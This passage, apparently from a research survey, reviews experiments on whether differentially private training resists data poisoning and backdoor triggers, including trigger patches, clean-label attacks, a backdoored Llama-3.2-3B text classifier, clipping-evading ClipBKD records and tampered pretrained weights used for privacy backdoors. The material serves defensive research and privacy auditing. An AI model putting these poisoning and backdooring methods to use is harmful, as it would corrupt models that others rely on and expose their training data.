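| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 | 10.41 to 88.02 | 37% |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 | 9.14 to 57.76 | 28% |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 | 7.07 to 41.87 | 19% |

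By this measure, privacy made the outcome worse for every target, and stronger privacy made it worse still. A defender who lowered ε from 2 to 0.5 to get a better group-privacy bound would have roughly tripled the median score on MNIST. Ordinary training was 100% accurate on both datasets.

Oprea and Jagielski then tested whether poisoning and privacy hurt the same points. For each of 100 points, they measured how much a single mislabelled copy raised the ordinary model's loss, and how many of 250 private models classified the point correctly. The points that poisoning damaged most were also the ones that private models most often got wrong. The correlation between the two measures was −0.96 on the artificial data at ε = 0.5. On MNIST at ε = 1 it was −0.83, with the harm from poisoning on a logarithmic scale.

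A likely reason is that both kinds of harm depend on the distance to the decision boundary. If a 3 looks like a 5, a small push in the wrong direction changes the prediction, whether it comes from an attacker or from the privacy noise b.

### Clipping without noise

Private training had nevertheless resisted some attacks in earlier experiments, including experiments on gradient shaping, a defence that uses DP-SGD's clipping and noise. To explain this, Oprea and Jagielski repeated the MNIST attack on a model trained by gradient descent with clipping but no noise, which provides no differential privacy guarantee.

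Clipping weakens this attack because the mislabelled copies have the longest gradients before clipping. With records of length 1, a copy that contradicts a confident model has a gradient close to 1, and a clipping bound of 0.1 removes nine tenths of it. Correctly labelled records that the model predicts with more than 90% confidence have gradients shorter than 0.1, so clipping leaves them unchanged. Clipping can still reduce accuracy because it shortens the gradients of correctly labelled records that the model predicts less well.

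| C | Accuracy | Median V | Middle half of V | Targets with V below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | 1.09 to 21.06 | under 25% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 0.01 to 5.00 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | −0.50 to 2.08 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | −0.57 to 3.50 | 50% |

Without clipping, the accuracy was 95.7%. Friendly fire was also low. Even with a stricter threshold of T = 0.01, its median was at or near zero for every C.

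Oprea and Jagielski conclude from these results that the earlier successes probably came from robust parts inside the private algorithms, not from the privacy guarantee. Such parts are common because they reduce the noise needed for privacy. An average that leaves out extreme values, for instance, changes little when one record changes. Oprea and Jagielski still don't advise against private training. Where a system needs privacy anyway, they regard any robustness that comes with it as an added benefit.

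The evidence for clipping is weaker than the evidence against objective perturbation. The appendix gives 20 targets for this experiment too, which means clipping beat ordinary training on 9 of them at C = 0.1, 12 at C = 0.2 and 10 at C = 0.4. If each target were a fair coin toss, clipping would win on 12 or more about a quarter of the time. Each score also comes from only 25 training runs.

The two experiments are also hard to compare. The ordinary model was 100% accurate in one and 95.7% accurate in the other, which used a different training method, so the scores measure harm against different baselines. The private model with ε = 2 was more accurate than the ordinary model in the clipping experiment. Oprea and Jagielski reported no run with both clipping and noise, which would have shown directly whether adding noise to clipped training helps or hurts.

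*Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on a poisoning attack against neural networks, cites the gradient-shaping experiments as showing that noise is the key factor in the protection. Its own test of private training varied only the noise and clipped the average of each batch instead of each record, so it could not show what clipping individual records contributes. Oprea and Jagielski point to two results that their account does not explain. Sun and colleagues (2019) found that noise in federated learning gave some protection beyond clipping, and Du and colleagues (2019) found that private training helped with detecting backdoors. Oprea and Jagielski suggest that noise may affect the training of large networks in a way that it does not affect logistic regression.

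*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, found that many poisoning attacks do much worse against clipped training, but that an attacker can design records to get around clipping. The five mislabelled copies were not designed to do this.

### Private poisoned against private clean

The vulnerability score compares a private model trained on poisoned data with an ordinary model trained on clean data. These models differ in two ways, and the score can be split accordingly:

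V = (P₁ − P₀) / (L₁ − L₀) + (P₀ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

Vulnerability includes both the harm the poison does to a private model (the fraction with P₁ − P₀) and the harm privacy does without an attacker (the fraction with P₀ − L₀).

Suppose poisoning raises the ordinary model's loss on the target from 0.02 to 0.07 and the private model's loss from 0.50 to 0.52. The increase is 0.05 for the ordinary model and 0.02 for the private one, so privacy has reduced the effect of the attack by 60%. The vulnerability score is still (0.52 − 0.02)/0.05 = 10, which looks ten times worse than having no defence. The poison accounts for 0.4 of that score and the noise for 9.6.

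In this example, whether private training appears to resist the attack depends on the baseline. The loss rises by 4% between the two private models, which suggests resistance, but a comparison with the ordinary model suggests that private training is a terrible defence. Ma and colleagues were comparing private models with each other when they found that ten altered records had little effect, so Oprea and Jagielski say that their own results do not contradict that work.

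The paper does not report P₀, so we cannot split the published scores in this way. The friendly-fire figures suggest that P₀ − L₀ was often large. For the median MNIST point at ε = 1, 28% of the private models had a loss more than 0.1 above the ordinary model's, with no poison in the data. The score's denominator, L₁ − L₀, is also small on MNIST because five copies among about 11,500 images hardly change an ordinary model. Dividing by it magnifies the extra loss from private training, which probably explains why the scores are so much higher on MNIST than on the artificial data.

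The clipping results have the same problem. The highest median score, 5.67, belongs to the setting with the lowest accuracy, so clipping may have done better than objective perturbation partly because it reduced accuracy less. Some scores are negative, which means the clipped model did better on the target *with* the poison than the ordinary model did without it, and removing the poison's effect cannot explain that.

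The experiment supports Oprea and Jagielski's practical advice better than their statement that privacy "frequently makes models more vulnerable to attack". A developer who adopts objective perturbation purely for security would end up with a worse model, attacked or not. In the example, even after poisoning, the ordinary model is far better on the target, at 0.07 against the private model's 0.52. But the scores don't show that the attacker gains more from poisoning a private model than an ordinary one.

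### What the guarantee could have promised

Theory gives little reason to expect the guarantee to stop five records at these settings. The survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) says that a private algorithm automatically tolerates corruption in a fraction of about 1/(εn) of its n records, or about 1/ε records. That is about two records at ε = 0.5, one at ε = 1 and less than one at ε = 2.

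The connection is much stronger in the other direction. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) proves that a robust algorithm can be turned into a private one with roughly the same error if it tolerates enough corrupted records. The required number grows with the dimension and with 1/ε. This agrees with Oprea and Jagielski's view that robustness helps build private algorithms, while privacy alone provides only a little robustness.

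Private algorithms that almost never fail are an exception. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022), by Georgiev and Hopkins, shows that they can tolerate far more corruption, because the group-privacy factor multiplies a very small failure probability. For five replaced records, the factor e^(5ε) is about 12 at ε = 0.5, 148 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 2. To keep the chance of misclassifying a target below 1% under attack at ε = 1, the private model would have to misclassify it in fewer than one in 14,800 clean training runs. The private MNIST models at ε = 1 misclassified about 5% of images on average, and the correlations suggest that the rate was highest for the images that were easiest to poison.

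## Image triggers against DP-SGD and teacher ensembles

Oprea and Jagielski suspected that clipping explained much of the resistance that earlier experiments had found in private training. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran some of those experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020). They wanted one defence against every kind of poisoning, so they looked for a property that all poisoned records share and found it in the gradients.

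### Longer gradients that point elsewhere

Hong and colleagues compared the average gradients of poisoned and clean images during training on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grayscale clothing images. In one test, they overlaid a coat on each of 100 dress images and kept the label "dress". The poisoned gradients were larger in magnitude than the clean ones and pointed in an opposing direction. Both differences became clearer as the coat became more visible.

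One experiment took a network already trained on clean images and continued training it with copies of 1% of the images, each with a white square pasted on and labelled "coat". The poisoned and clean gradients differed greatly at first, but the difference shrank. By the end, the poisoned gradients were small and pointed in a direction almost unrelated to that of the clean ones. The network had learned the square as a new feature that hardly conflicted with what it had already learned about clothes. This suggests that clipping limits a trigger mainly early in training, before the model has learned it.

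Hong and colleagues proposed gradient shaping, which covers any method that limits the length of gradients and reduces differences in their direction. DP-SGD was convenient for this because it already clips gradients and adds noise to them. They chose settings that reduced the damage from poisoning without considering ε, so many of their models had no meaningful privacy guarantee.

The table shows their main results. The first two attacks are meant to lower accuracy on all inputs, and their figures give the share of accuracy lost to the poison. The others use slightly altered records with correct labels to try to make the model misclassify one chosen input, and their figures give the attacker's success rate.

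| Attack | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random false labels (FashionMNIST) | 2.8% | 1.1% | no further gain |
| Optimised poison (FashionMNIST) | 17.8% | no gain, 21.7% at C = 2 | no gain |
| One altered record (purchase data) | 46.6% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| One altered image (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 21% | 21% |
| Several altered records (purchase data) | 100% | over 94% | 7.1% |

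On the purchase data, clipping did well against a single altered record, and the model lost less than 10% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the model lost 48% of its accuracy with the best clipping bound. With a setting that included noise, it lost 15% for the same protection.

Attackers who could plant several records got round clipping by adding more. Reducing C from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of records they needed from 1.1 to 5.4, but they still nearly always succeeded. Noise with σ = 0.4 stopped most of these attacks, and the successful ones needed 27.5 records on average, but it also removed 75% of the model's accuracy. These results help to explain why later researchers disagree about what the paper showed. Clipping protected against one planted record and noise against several, but noise that reduces accuracy this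 much is hardly a successful defence.

The optimised poison, which consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images, defeated both DP-SGD and teacher ensembles. Hong and colleagues call this poison unrealistic because anyone who looked at the data would notice it. However, it is close to the worst case for DP-SGD, in which many records push the model in the same direction. The model fitted the copies first and then adjusted slightly to the real images.

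None of these runs used a trigger. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) describes the outcome of gradient shaping on backdoors as "not promising", although Hong and colleagues had only measured the gradients of triggered images and never trained a model on them with DP-SGD. Razmi and colleagues ran that test.

### A patch on half of one class

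The attack follows *BadNets*. Razmi and colleagues randomly picked a base class and a target class. They pasted a 4×4-pixel patch into the bottom right corner of half the base-class images and gave these images the target label. They measured the ASR only on patched test images from the base class.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST model was a small network trained from scratch. The CIFAR-10 model was ResNet50, a large network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. Its features were kept fixed, and only the final layers, which turn those features into a label, were trained. Without a defence, the MNIST model reached 98.9% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, and the CIFAR-10 model reached 91.2% accuracy and an ASR of 98.1%.

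Training with DP-SGD lowered the attack success rate (ASR). Adding more noise reduced both the ASR and the accuracy. For the same reduction in ASR, accuracy fell less with plain gradient descent than with RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

The clipping bound C had a less regular effect. With the noise multiplier fixed at 5.6, neither accuracy nor ASR rose or fell steadily as C changed, and the ASR pattern depended on the step size. Razmi and colleagues suspect that with small steps, heavy noise and a small C, the model could hardly learn what ordinary images look like but still learned the patch, which is the same in every poisoned image. A developer who does not know the attack would find it hard to choose C well.

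For a given noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps, ε does not depend on the clipping norm C, the step size or the optimiser. Models with the same privacy guarantee differed in how well they resisted the same trigger patch, so a developer cannot use ε to tell how well a model will resist a backdoor.

### Teachers that vote

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is an alternative to DP-SGD for training a private network. It splits the private data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers label a set of public images by voting, and a student model trains on the labeled images. Only the student is released. One private record can affect only one teacher, and so at most one vote per image. Random noise added to the vote counts can hide a single vote, which gives the student its privacy guarantee.

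Razmi and colleagues used a version that adds noise twice. It first adds selection noise to the count for the most popular label. If the noisy count is below a threshold, the student never sees that image. Otherwise, the method adds result noise to all the counts, and the label with the highest noisy count becomes the student's label. Each answered query uses some of the privacy budget.

The CIFAR-10 experiments usually used 200 teachers. One fifth of the training images served as public data, which left 40,000 private images, or 200 for each teacher. Razmi and colleagues let the student query the teachers on all 10,000 public images. The original PATE paper used about 1,000 queries, but using so few here would have removed most of the patched images from the student's data and made the comparison with other methods unfair.

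The threshold made the largest difference. Raising it lowered the ASR with very little loss of accuracy, because it removed images on which the teachers disagreed, and these often included patched images. Adding teachers also lowered the ASR, but accuracy fell because each teacher had less data. Result noise lowered the ASR only at levels that badly damaged accuracy. Even with a noise level of 175, nearly as large as the number of teachers, ε was still about 4 because there were so many queries.

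PATE with its noise switched off had the best combination of accuracy and ASR of all the methods. That model has no differential privacy guarantee. Splitting the data and applying the threshold protected it, and a developer could use both without any interest in privacy.

Splitting the data among teachers by itself guarantees that a few planted records can change only a few votes. Suppose 180 of 200 teachers agree on an image's label after clean training. Each planted record reaches one teacher, so an attacker needs at least 80 records to tie the vote. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses a similar argument for Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that also trains models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. If an attacker changes R records and there are N parts, at most a fraction R/N of the models can change,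 whatever those records contain.

PATE must have withstood the attack on half a class for a different reason, because nearly every teacher would have trained on patched images. About 2,000 of the 2,500 patched images would have been in the private data, an average of ten per teacher. But each teacher had only about ten patched and ten clean images of the base class to learn from. Many probably learned the patch poorly, and the threshold then discarded the images on which too few teachers agreed.

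### Privacy for the labels only

Sometimes only the labels in a dataset are sensitive. For instance, a company may treat the films it shows users as public but the users' ratings as private. Label differential privacy (label-DP) applies the usual inequality to datasets that contain the same inputs and differ in one label. Label-DP requires less noise than standard differential privacy, so models tend to be more accurate.

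Razmi and colleagues expected label-DP to help against backdoors because a trigger works through its association with a false label. They tried two methods:

- LP-2ST trains in two stages and randomises labels in the same way as the coin-toss survey. The model from the first stage predicts the most likely classes for each remaining image, and the method then chooses the random label from these.
- ALIBI adds noise to every label once, before training, and then uses the model's own predictions during training to estimate what the true labels were.

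With ε = 1 and ten possible classes, randomised response keeps the given label only 23% of the time (e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.23). If the first-stage model in LP-2ST narrows the choice to two classes, randomised response keeps the label 73% of the time. For a patched image, those two classes are probably the base class and the target class, because the image still looks like the base class. Replacing the false label therefore often restores the true one.

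At ε = 1, LP-2ST reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 39%, with 78% accuracy. ALIBI lowered accuracy and ASR roughly in proportion. DP-SGD was the best of the private methods at ε = 0.5.

### When the attacker poisons a tenth of the class

Half a class is an unusually large amount of poison, and a real attacker would probably use less to avoid notice. Razmi and colleagues therefore fixed ε at 1 and varied the share of the base class that carried the patch. Accuracy hardly changed as the share varied, but the ASR rose with it. At 10% or less, the ASR was close to zero for DP-SGD, LP-2ST and ALIBI, though these methods lowered accuracy by about ten points.

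They then looked for the weakest privacy that kept the ASR at or below 1% when the attacker poisoned 10% of the class. The next table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy | ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.7% | 2 | 140 s |
| PATE | 85.0% | infinite (no noise) | 220 s |
| ALIBI | 89.5% | 2, labels only | 59 s |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9, labels only | 58 s |

DP-SGD was only 2.6 points less accurate than the undefended model. This is some of the best evidence that private training can resist a backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. PATE did worse here than against the larger attack because its teachers and student each learn from less data, which lowers accuracy even when there is little poison to remove.

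Razmi and colleagues consider these results compatible with the theorem of Ma, Zhu and Hsu, since both link the attack's success to the number of poisoned records. But the theorem cannot explain the results. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 10% is 500 records. At ε = 1, the group-privacy factor for 500 records is e^500, or about 10^217. Even the tighter Gaussian calculation offers almost no protection after about 20 records. The guarantee would therefore have permitted an ASR of 100%. PATE kept the ASR low without any guarantee. For ALIBI and LP-2ST, the theorem does not cover the whole attack, because label-DP does not limit the effect of changes to the images.

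The size of the noise does not explain the result for DP-SGD either, at least not simply. Razmi and colleagues list batches of 512 images and 50 passes over the data. With these settings, the approximate formula for μ gives a noise multiplier of about 2.8 at ε = 1. If 500 planted gradients always had length C and pointed the same way, their total push over the whole run would be about 130 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction.

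The planted gradients were probably much less effective than this. Apart from the patch, the 500 poisoned images look like the 4,500 clean images of the same class, which pull the model towards the true label. Only the patch consistently supports the false label. A model that learns slowly and imprecisely may therefore learn the class but not the patch. The training curves fit this explanation. Without noise, the model's error on patched images fell below its error on clean images within a few passes, but at ε = 1 it stayed above. Razmi and colleagues suggest stopping private training early, before the model learns the patch.

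They report the undefended ASR only for the attack on half the class, so it is unclear how much the near-zero ASR at 10% is due to the defences and how much to the weaker attack.

### A defence with a proof

In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) use the same theorem to claim a provable defense against backdoors. They change the training images instead of the gradients, averaging k images and their labels (a technique called mixup) and adding random noise to every pixel. Each original image contributes only 1/k of the mixture, so less noise is needed to hide it. They prove that the result is differentially private and insert its ε into the bound of Ma and colleagues.

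The proof is correct in form, but its guarantee is weak at the noise levels tested. For 50,000 mixtures of four images each and the strongest noise tested, the formula gives ε of about 25, which allows a single poisoned record to change a probability by a factor of up to e^25, or about 70 billion. The theorem also assumes that the pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so on the usual scale from 0 to 1 the differences can add up to far more.

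Their tests with patches used no noise, so these models were not private. When the attacker patched 10% of the images in the target class, the attack succeeded 45.6% of the time against ordinary training and 23.9% against mixup. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image onto another, reduced the success rate to 7.0% and slightly raised accuracy on clean images. When the attacker patched the whole class, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against mixup and 14.1% against CutMix.

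Borgnia and colleagues say that private methods defend better than the guaranteed bound because the worst case rarely occurs. As with PATE, most of the protection against the patch seems to have come from a part of the method that gives no privacy by itself.

### Other triggers and other attackers

Razmi and colleagues tested one fixed patch with false labels and an attacker who did not adapt to the defence. Their CIFAR-10 model also had frozen features. The digit classifier in *BadNets* developed filters that responded to the trigger, but frozen layers cannot do this, so the final layers have to recognise the patch from features learned from ImageNet. This may have made the attack easier to stop, but it is probably not the whole explanation, since the MNIST network was trained from scratch and showed similar trends as ε varied.

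Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, used DP-SGD as a baseline for their own defence and got very different results. They trained a whole network on CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.1. They poisoned 1% of the training images (again 500) for the patch and clean-label attacks, and 5% for the blended and warped triggers, which change the whole image. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the poisoning.

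| Trigger | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 checkerboard | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2×2 checkerboard | 100% | 99.7% |
| 2×2 random pattern | 98.5% | 4.1% |
| Four corners, clean label | 88.6% | 99.4% |
| Blended cartoon picture | 98.5% | 67.9% |
| Blended random pattern | 100% | 99.9% |
| Slight warping of the image | 95.0% | 57.6% |

DP-SGD reduced accuracy from about 94% to 71% and still failed against most of the triggers. The clean-label attack was more successful against DP-SGD than against ordinary training. A 2×2 checkerboard trigger almost always worked, while a random pattern of the same size almost never did, so a test with only the random pattern would have made DP-SGD look very effective. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, DP-SGD also stopped the 2×2 checkerboard, with an ASR of 4.3%, but the model's accuracy was only 24%.

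This does not refute Razmi and colleagues, because noise of 0.1 is far below the level of about 2.8 needed for ε = 1 in their setting and gives no useful privacy guarantee. Gao and colleagues in effect tested clipping with a little noise, and their results are evidence against the idea that clipping alone can stop a 500-image backdoor. More noise might have stopped the checkerboard triggers, but the model had already lost 23 points of accuracy.

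Recent work has not tested this much further. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defence evaluations, found that researchers test the great majority of defences only against attacks with false labels. They rarely test against clean-label attacks and almost never against attackers who know the defence. *SoK* also tested selected defences on harder datasets and against adaptive attacks, and they performed substantially worse than published claims.

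Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report a more careful measurement in *AMULET*, which presents a software library for testing how defences affect other risks. They used text instead of images, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to classify 67,349 short texts. The trigger was a meaningless word, and poisoned texts carried a false label. They report the ASR without a defence for every amount of poison, a baseline missing from the 10% result for image patches.

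| Poisoned records | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, ε = 8 | ASR, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training stopped a 67-record poisoning attack that almost always worked without it, but did not stop an attack with 3,367 records. At ε = 8, private training lowered accuracy by no more than two points. A study that tested only one of these attack sizes would have overstated or understated the protection.

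Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to group privacy, which is consistent with its direction but not with the numbers. The theorem gives useful protection for only one record at ε = 8 and a handful at ε = 1, yet DP-SGD suppressed 67 records almost equally well at both. If the guarantee were responsible, suppression should have been much stronger at ε = 1. Something the two training runs share, such as clipping or slower learning of rare patterns, is a better explanation.

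Their attacker uses a fixed word and false labels and does not adapt, so the experiment does not fill the main research gap. Gao and colleagues' clean-label result, obtained with hardly any noise, is still a reason for caution.

With certificates, a defender doesn't have to guess what an attacker will try. Those in *Provable Robustness* cover both clean-label and adaptive attacks, but only if the attacker changes a limited number of records and the trigger is slight. One of the paper's MNIST experiments allows a test image to change by a distance of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white 4×4 patch on a black background changes the image by 4, twenty times that limit.

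## Poisoned records designed to survive gradient clipping

An attacker who knows that the trainer clips gradients can plant records that keep most of their influence after clipping. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea designed such an attack, ClipBKD, and used it to measure privacy. If someone can tell from a trained model whether its training data included a few planted records, those records must have influenced the model. Under the definition of DP, the size of that influence implies a lower bound on ε. Proofs give only an upper bound, so the true ε lies between the two.

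### Why clipping weakens an ordinary backdoor

Jagielski and colleagues first tried an ordinary patch, a white 5×5-pixel square in the corner of FashionMNIST images. Even when training used clipping but no noise, the patch had so little detectable effect that they could conclude only that ε was at least 0.11.

Patch attacks use false labels to produce long gradients. Without clipping, an attacker who doubles the length of these gradients needs half as many poisoned records, but clipping removes this advantage.

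How much a poisoned record's push on the model stands out also depends on its direction. Training twice on the same clean data produces different models because the batches are random, and the models differ most in directions where the clean gradients vary a lot. An ordinary patch pushes the model in a more or less arbitrary direction. If clean models already vary widely in that direction, only a large push will stand out, and clipping keeps the push small.

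ClipBKD places its records in the direction where the clean data vary least. If clean models vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 3 is hard to detect in the first direction but easy to detect in the second. The attacker finds the direction of least variation with singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions in a dataset by how far the records spread along them. The planted record has about the same norm as a real one. It carries the label to which a clean model assigns the lowest probability, so its gradient is still large. The attacker plants k identical copies and needs no separate trigger, because the planted input is the trigger.

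For logistic regression, the attacker does not need to know the model's parameters at each step. Each record's gradient is a multiple of its features, so if the data hardly vary in some direction, the gradients cannot vary much in that direction, whatever the parameters are. The attacker cannot avoid the privacy noise, though, because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

### From an attack to a lower limit on ε

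Let p₁ be the probability of some outcome when k records are poisoned, and p₀ its probability without them. Under pure DP, group privacy requires p₁ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀. Dividing by p₀, taking the logarithm and dividing by k gives

ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀) / k.

For ClipBKD, the outcome is that the model's response to the planted input exceeds its response to a blank one by more than a chosen threshold.

Suppose an auditor plants two records and sees this outcome in 300 of 500 poisoned models (60%) and 100 of 500 clean ones (20%). The ratio is 3, so the estimate for ε is (ln 3)/2, or 0.55. Chance may have affected both counts, so the auditor replaces the 60% with the lowest plausible value, 54%, and the 20% with the highest plausible value, 25%. This gives a lower limit for ε of about 0.39, with 99% confidence. If a developer had claimed ε = 0.3 for this training, the auditor would have strong evidence of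 a mistake in the proof or the code.

The number of models limits how large an ε an audit can show. Even if the outcome occurred in all 500 poisoned models and in none of the clean ones, the audit could only show that ε is at least 4.54 for one planted record. Planting more copies makes the poisoning easier to detect, but the formula divides by the number of copies, k, so the highest possible result for eight copies is 0.57. Jagielski and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight copies and reported the highest result. They trained 1,000 models to choose the threshold and another 1,000 to estimate the probabilities, so the choice of threshold could not bias the estimate.

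They also proved that, in the simple case of ridge regression with noise added to the finished parameters, ClipBKD measures a fixed fraction of the proven ε, apart from a tiny correction for δ. The fraction depends on the data and the regulariser, but by their formula it is at most about a sixth at δ = 10⁻⁵. A low ClipBKD measurement is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is very private.

### What ClipBKD measured

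Jagielski and colleagues trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on three datasets, which they reduced in size because they had to train so many models. They kept 6,000 FashionMNIST images of T-shirts and trousers, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, and 10,000 shopping records from Purchase-100, where the model assigns customers to 100 groups. On CIFAR-10, they trained only a small model on top of a network already trained on CIFAR-100.

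On FashionMNIST, ClipBKD measured 3.84 times as much leakage as the ordinary patch on average, and on CIFAR-10 the patch detected no leakage. ClipBKD also beat membership inference, an attack that predicts whether a record was in the training data from how well the model fits it. For the neural network on Purchase-100 with a proven ε of 4, ClipBKD measured an ε of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for membership inference. Most of the ClipBKD results were within a factor of about 12 of the proven ε, and the best was within a factor of 6.6.

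The gap narrowed when every run began from the same weights. The next table gives the measured ε for the neural network on FashionMNIST with a clipping bound of C = 1.

| Proven ε | Same starting weights in every run | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| none (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

Without noise, clipping did not reliably protect against the audit. When the starting weights were fixed, the auditor recognised every poisoned model, whichever clipping bound the trainer used. With random starting weights, the measured ε was only 0.42, and it fell to 0.10 at C = 0.5.

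Jagielski and colleagues found that C mattered a lot with random starting weights and little with fixed ones, probably because the random weights were hiding the attacker's push. Unlike the privacy noise, the variation in the starting weights does not shrink with C, so a smaller C makes the push harder to find.

On Purchase-100, the noise mattered much more. With ordinary random starting weights, the measured ε was between 1.52 and 4.52 without noise, depending on C, and about 0.3 with noise at a proven ε of 4. Training was longer and used larger steps and a regulariser, so the starting weights had less effect on the finished model. The two datasets suggest that clipping can reduce the poisoned records' effect on the model, but that something else, such as noise or random starting weights, is needed to hide it.

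All the FashionMNIST models had training accuracy between 96% and 98%, so a developer could not have told from accuracy alone which settings left the planted records with the most influence.

### Inserting gradients directly

The proof for DP-SGD covers much stronger attackers than ClipBKD's. They can see the model after every step and submit any gradient, as long as the trainer clips it and adds noise. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested six attackers with increasing levels of this power. In each test, the attacker prepares two datasets that differ in one record, the trainer picks one at random, and the attacker guesses which.

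The weakest attacker picks an ordinary record and can only query the finished model. For CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4, this attacker detected the record in 1.7% of the models trained on it and wrongly reported it in 0.2% of the others. The raw ratio of these rates would give an ε of about 2.1, but with so few detections, 1,000 trials could only support a measured ε of 0.31. The true leakage from an ordinary record may therefore be higher.

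A specially designed record leaked more than an ordinary one. Seeing every intermediate model helped the attacker little unless they could also change the planted record at each step. On the Purchase data with a proven ε of 2, having both abilities raised the measured ε from 0.25 to 0.37.

The next attacker directly inserts a gradient that isn't computed from any record. Following the same principle as ClipBKD, this gradient changes only the parameters that normally move least during training. The measured ε was 0.3 for a proven ε of 1, and the gap widened at larger values of ε.

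The strongest attacker also chooses the rest of the dataset and the training settings. Nasr and colleagues gave the other records the labels that the untrained model already predicted, so they had almost no gradient, and set the step size to zero to keep the model from changing. This left only the inserted gradient and the noise to observe. The measured ε was 3.6, close to the proven upper bound of 4. Nobody would train a model this way, but the proof covers it, so a better proof can't lower ε much unless it assumes a weaker attacker.

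Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, measured privacy loss close to the proven limit on ordinary datasets. Their attacker inserts a gradient that equals the clipping limit C in one parameter and zero in all others, so it hardly overlaps with the gradients of real records. After each step, the attacker checks the value of the noisy sum in that parameter. Because every step gives a new observation, the audit needs only two training runs, where earlier audits needed thousands.

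They also used the known shape of the noise. If a is the attacker's false-alarm rate and b the miss rate, Gaussian DP gives

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(b).

Suppose both error rates are 16%. The formula for pure DP gives ln(0.84/0.16), so ε is at least 1.7. The Gaussian formula gives μ ≈ 2, which corresponds to ε ≈ 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The same attack can look weak or nearly perfect depending on the formula. On the artificial worst-case dataset, Nasr and colleagues needed 100 million observations to reach the proven value with the general formula and 1,000 with the Gaussian one.

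The Gaussian calculation is sound for noise added directly to a gradient, but auditors also apply it to the outputs of finished models, which may not be Gaussian. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, warn that this can inflate the measured ε. Choosing the detection threshold on the same models used for the estimate can also inflate it. Many published audits that come close to the proven limit rely on both shortcuts.

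Audits can also catch mistakes in clipping or adding noise, which programmers often make. Nasr and colleagues found such bugs in code where earlier audits had missed them. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) needs only one training run with many planted test records or gradients, called canaries. With 100 canaries, it gives tighter limits for DP-SGD than competing one-run methods with nearly 2,500. It too assumes that the auditor can look inside the training process.

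### Choosing the starting weights

The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) used this to audit models without inserting gradients or looking inside them, by designing starting weights that make a record's influence as visible as possible. The table compares its results with those of Modi and colleagues, who planted a single image and reused ordinary starting weights. The proven ε is 10 in every case.

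| Audit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| One image altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| One ClipBKD image | 3.46 | 2.93 |
| Worst-case starting weights, full dataset | 6.48 | 4.96 |
| Worst-case starting weights, 1,000 records | 7.21 | 6.95 |

The two groups used different models and procedures, so small differences between their results mean little. But ClipBKD clearly beat an ordinary mislabelled image on CIFAR-10, and the designed weights gave much higher readings than any planted image with ordinary weights.

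An attacker may be able to choose the starting weights in practice, because many developers download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own data. Feng and Tramèr (2024) show in *Privacy Backdoors* that an attacker who tampers with these weights can reconstruct individual fine-tuning records. When the model is fine-tuned with DP, the tampered weights allow privacy attacks that come close to the proven limit. A privacy backdoor is meant to expose training data, whereas the backdoors in the earlier sections are meant to make the model misclassify triggered inputs.

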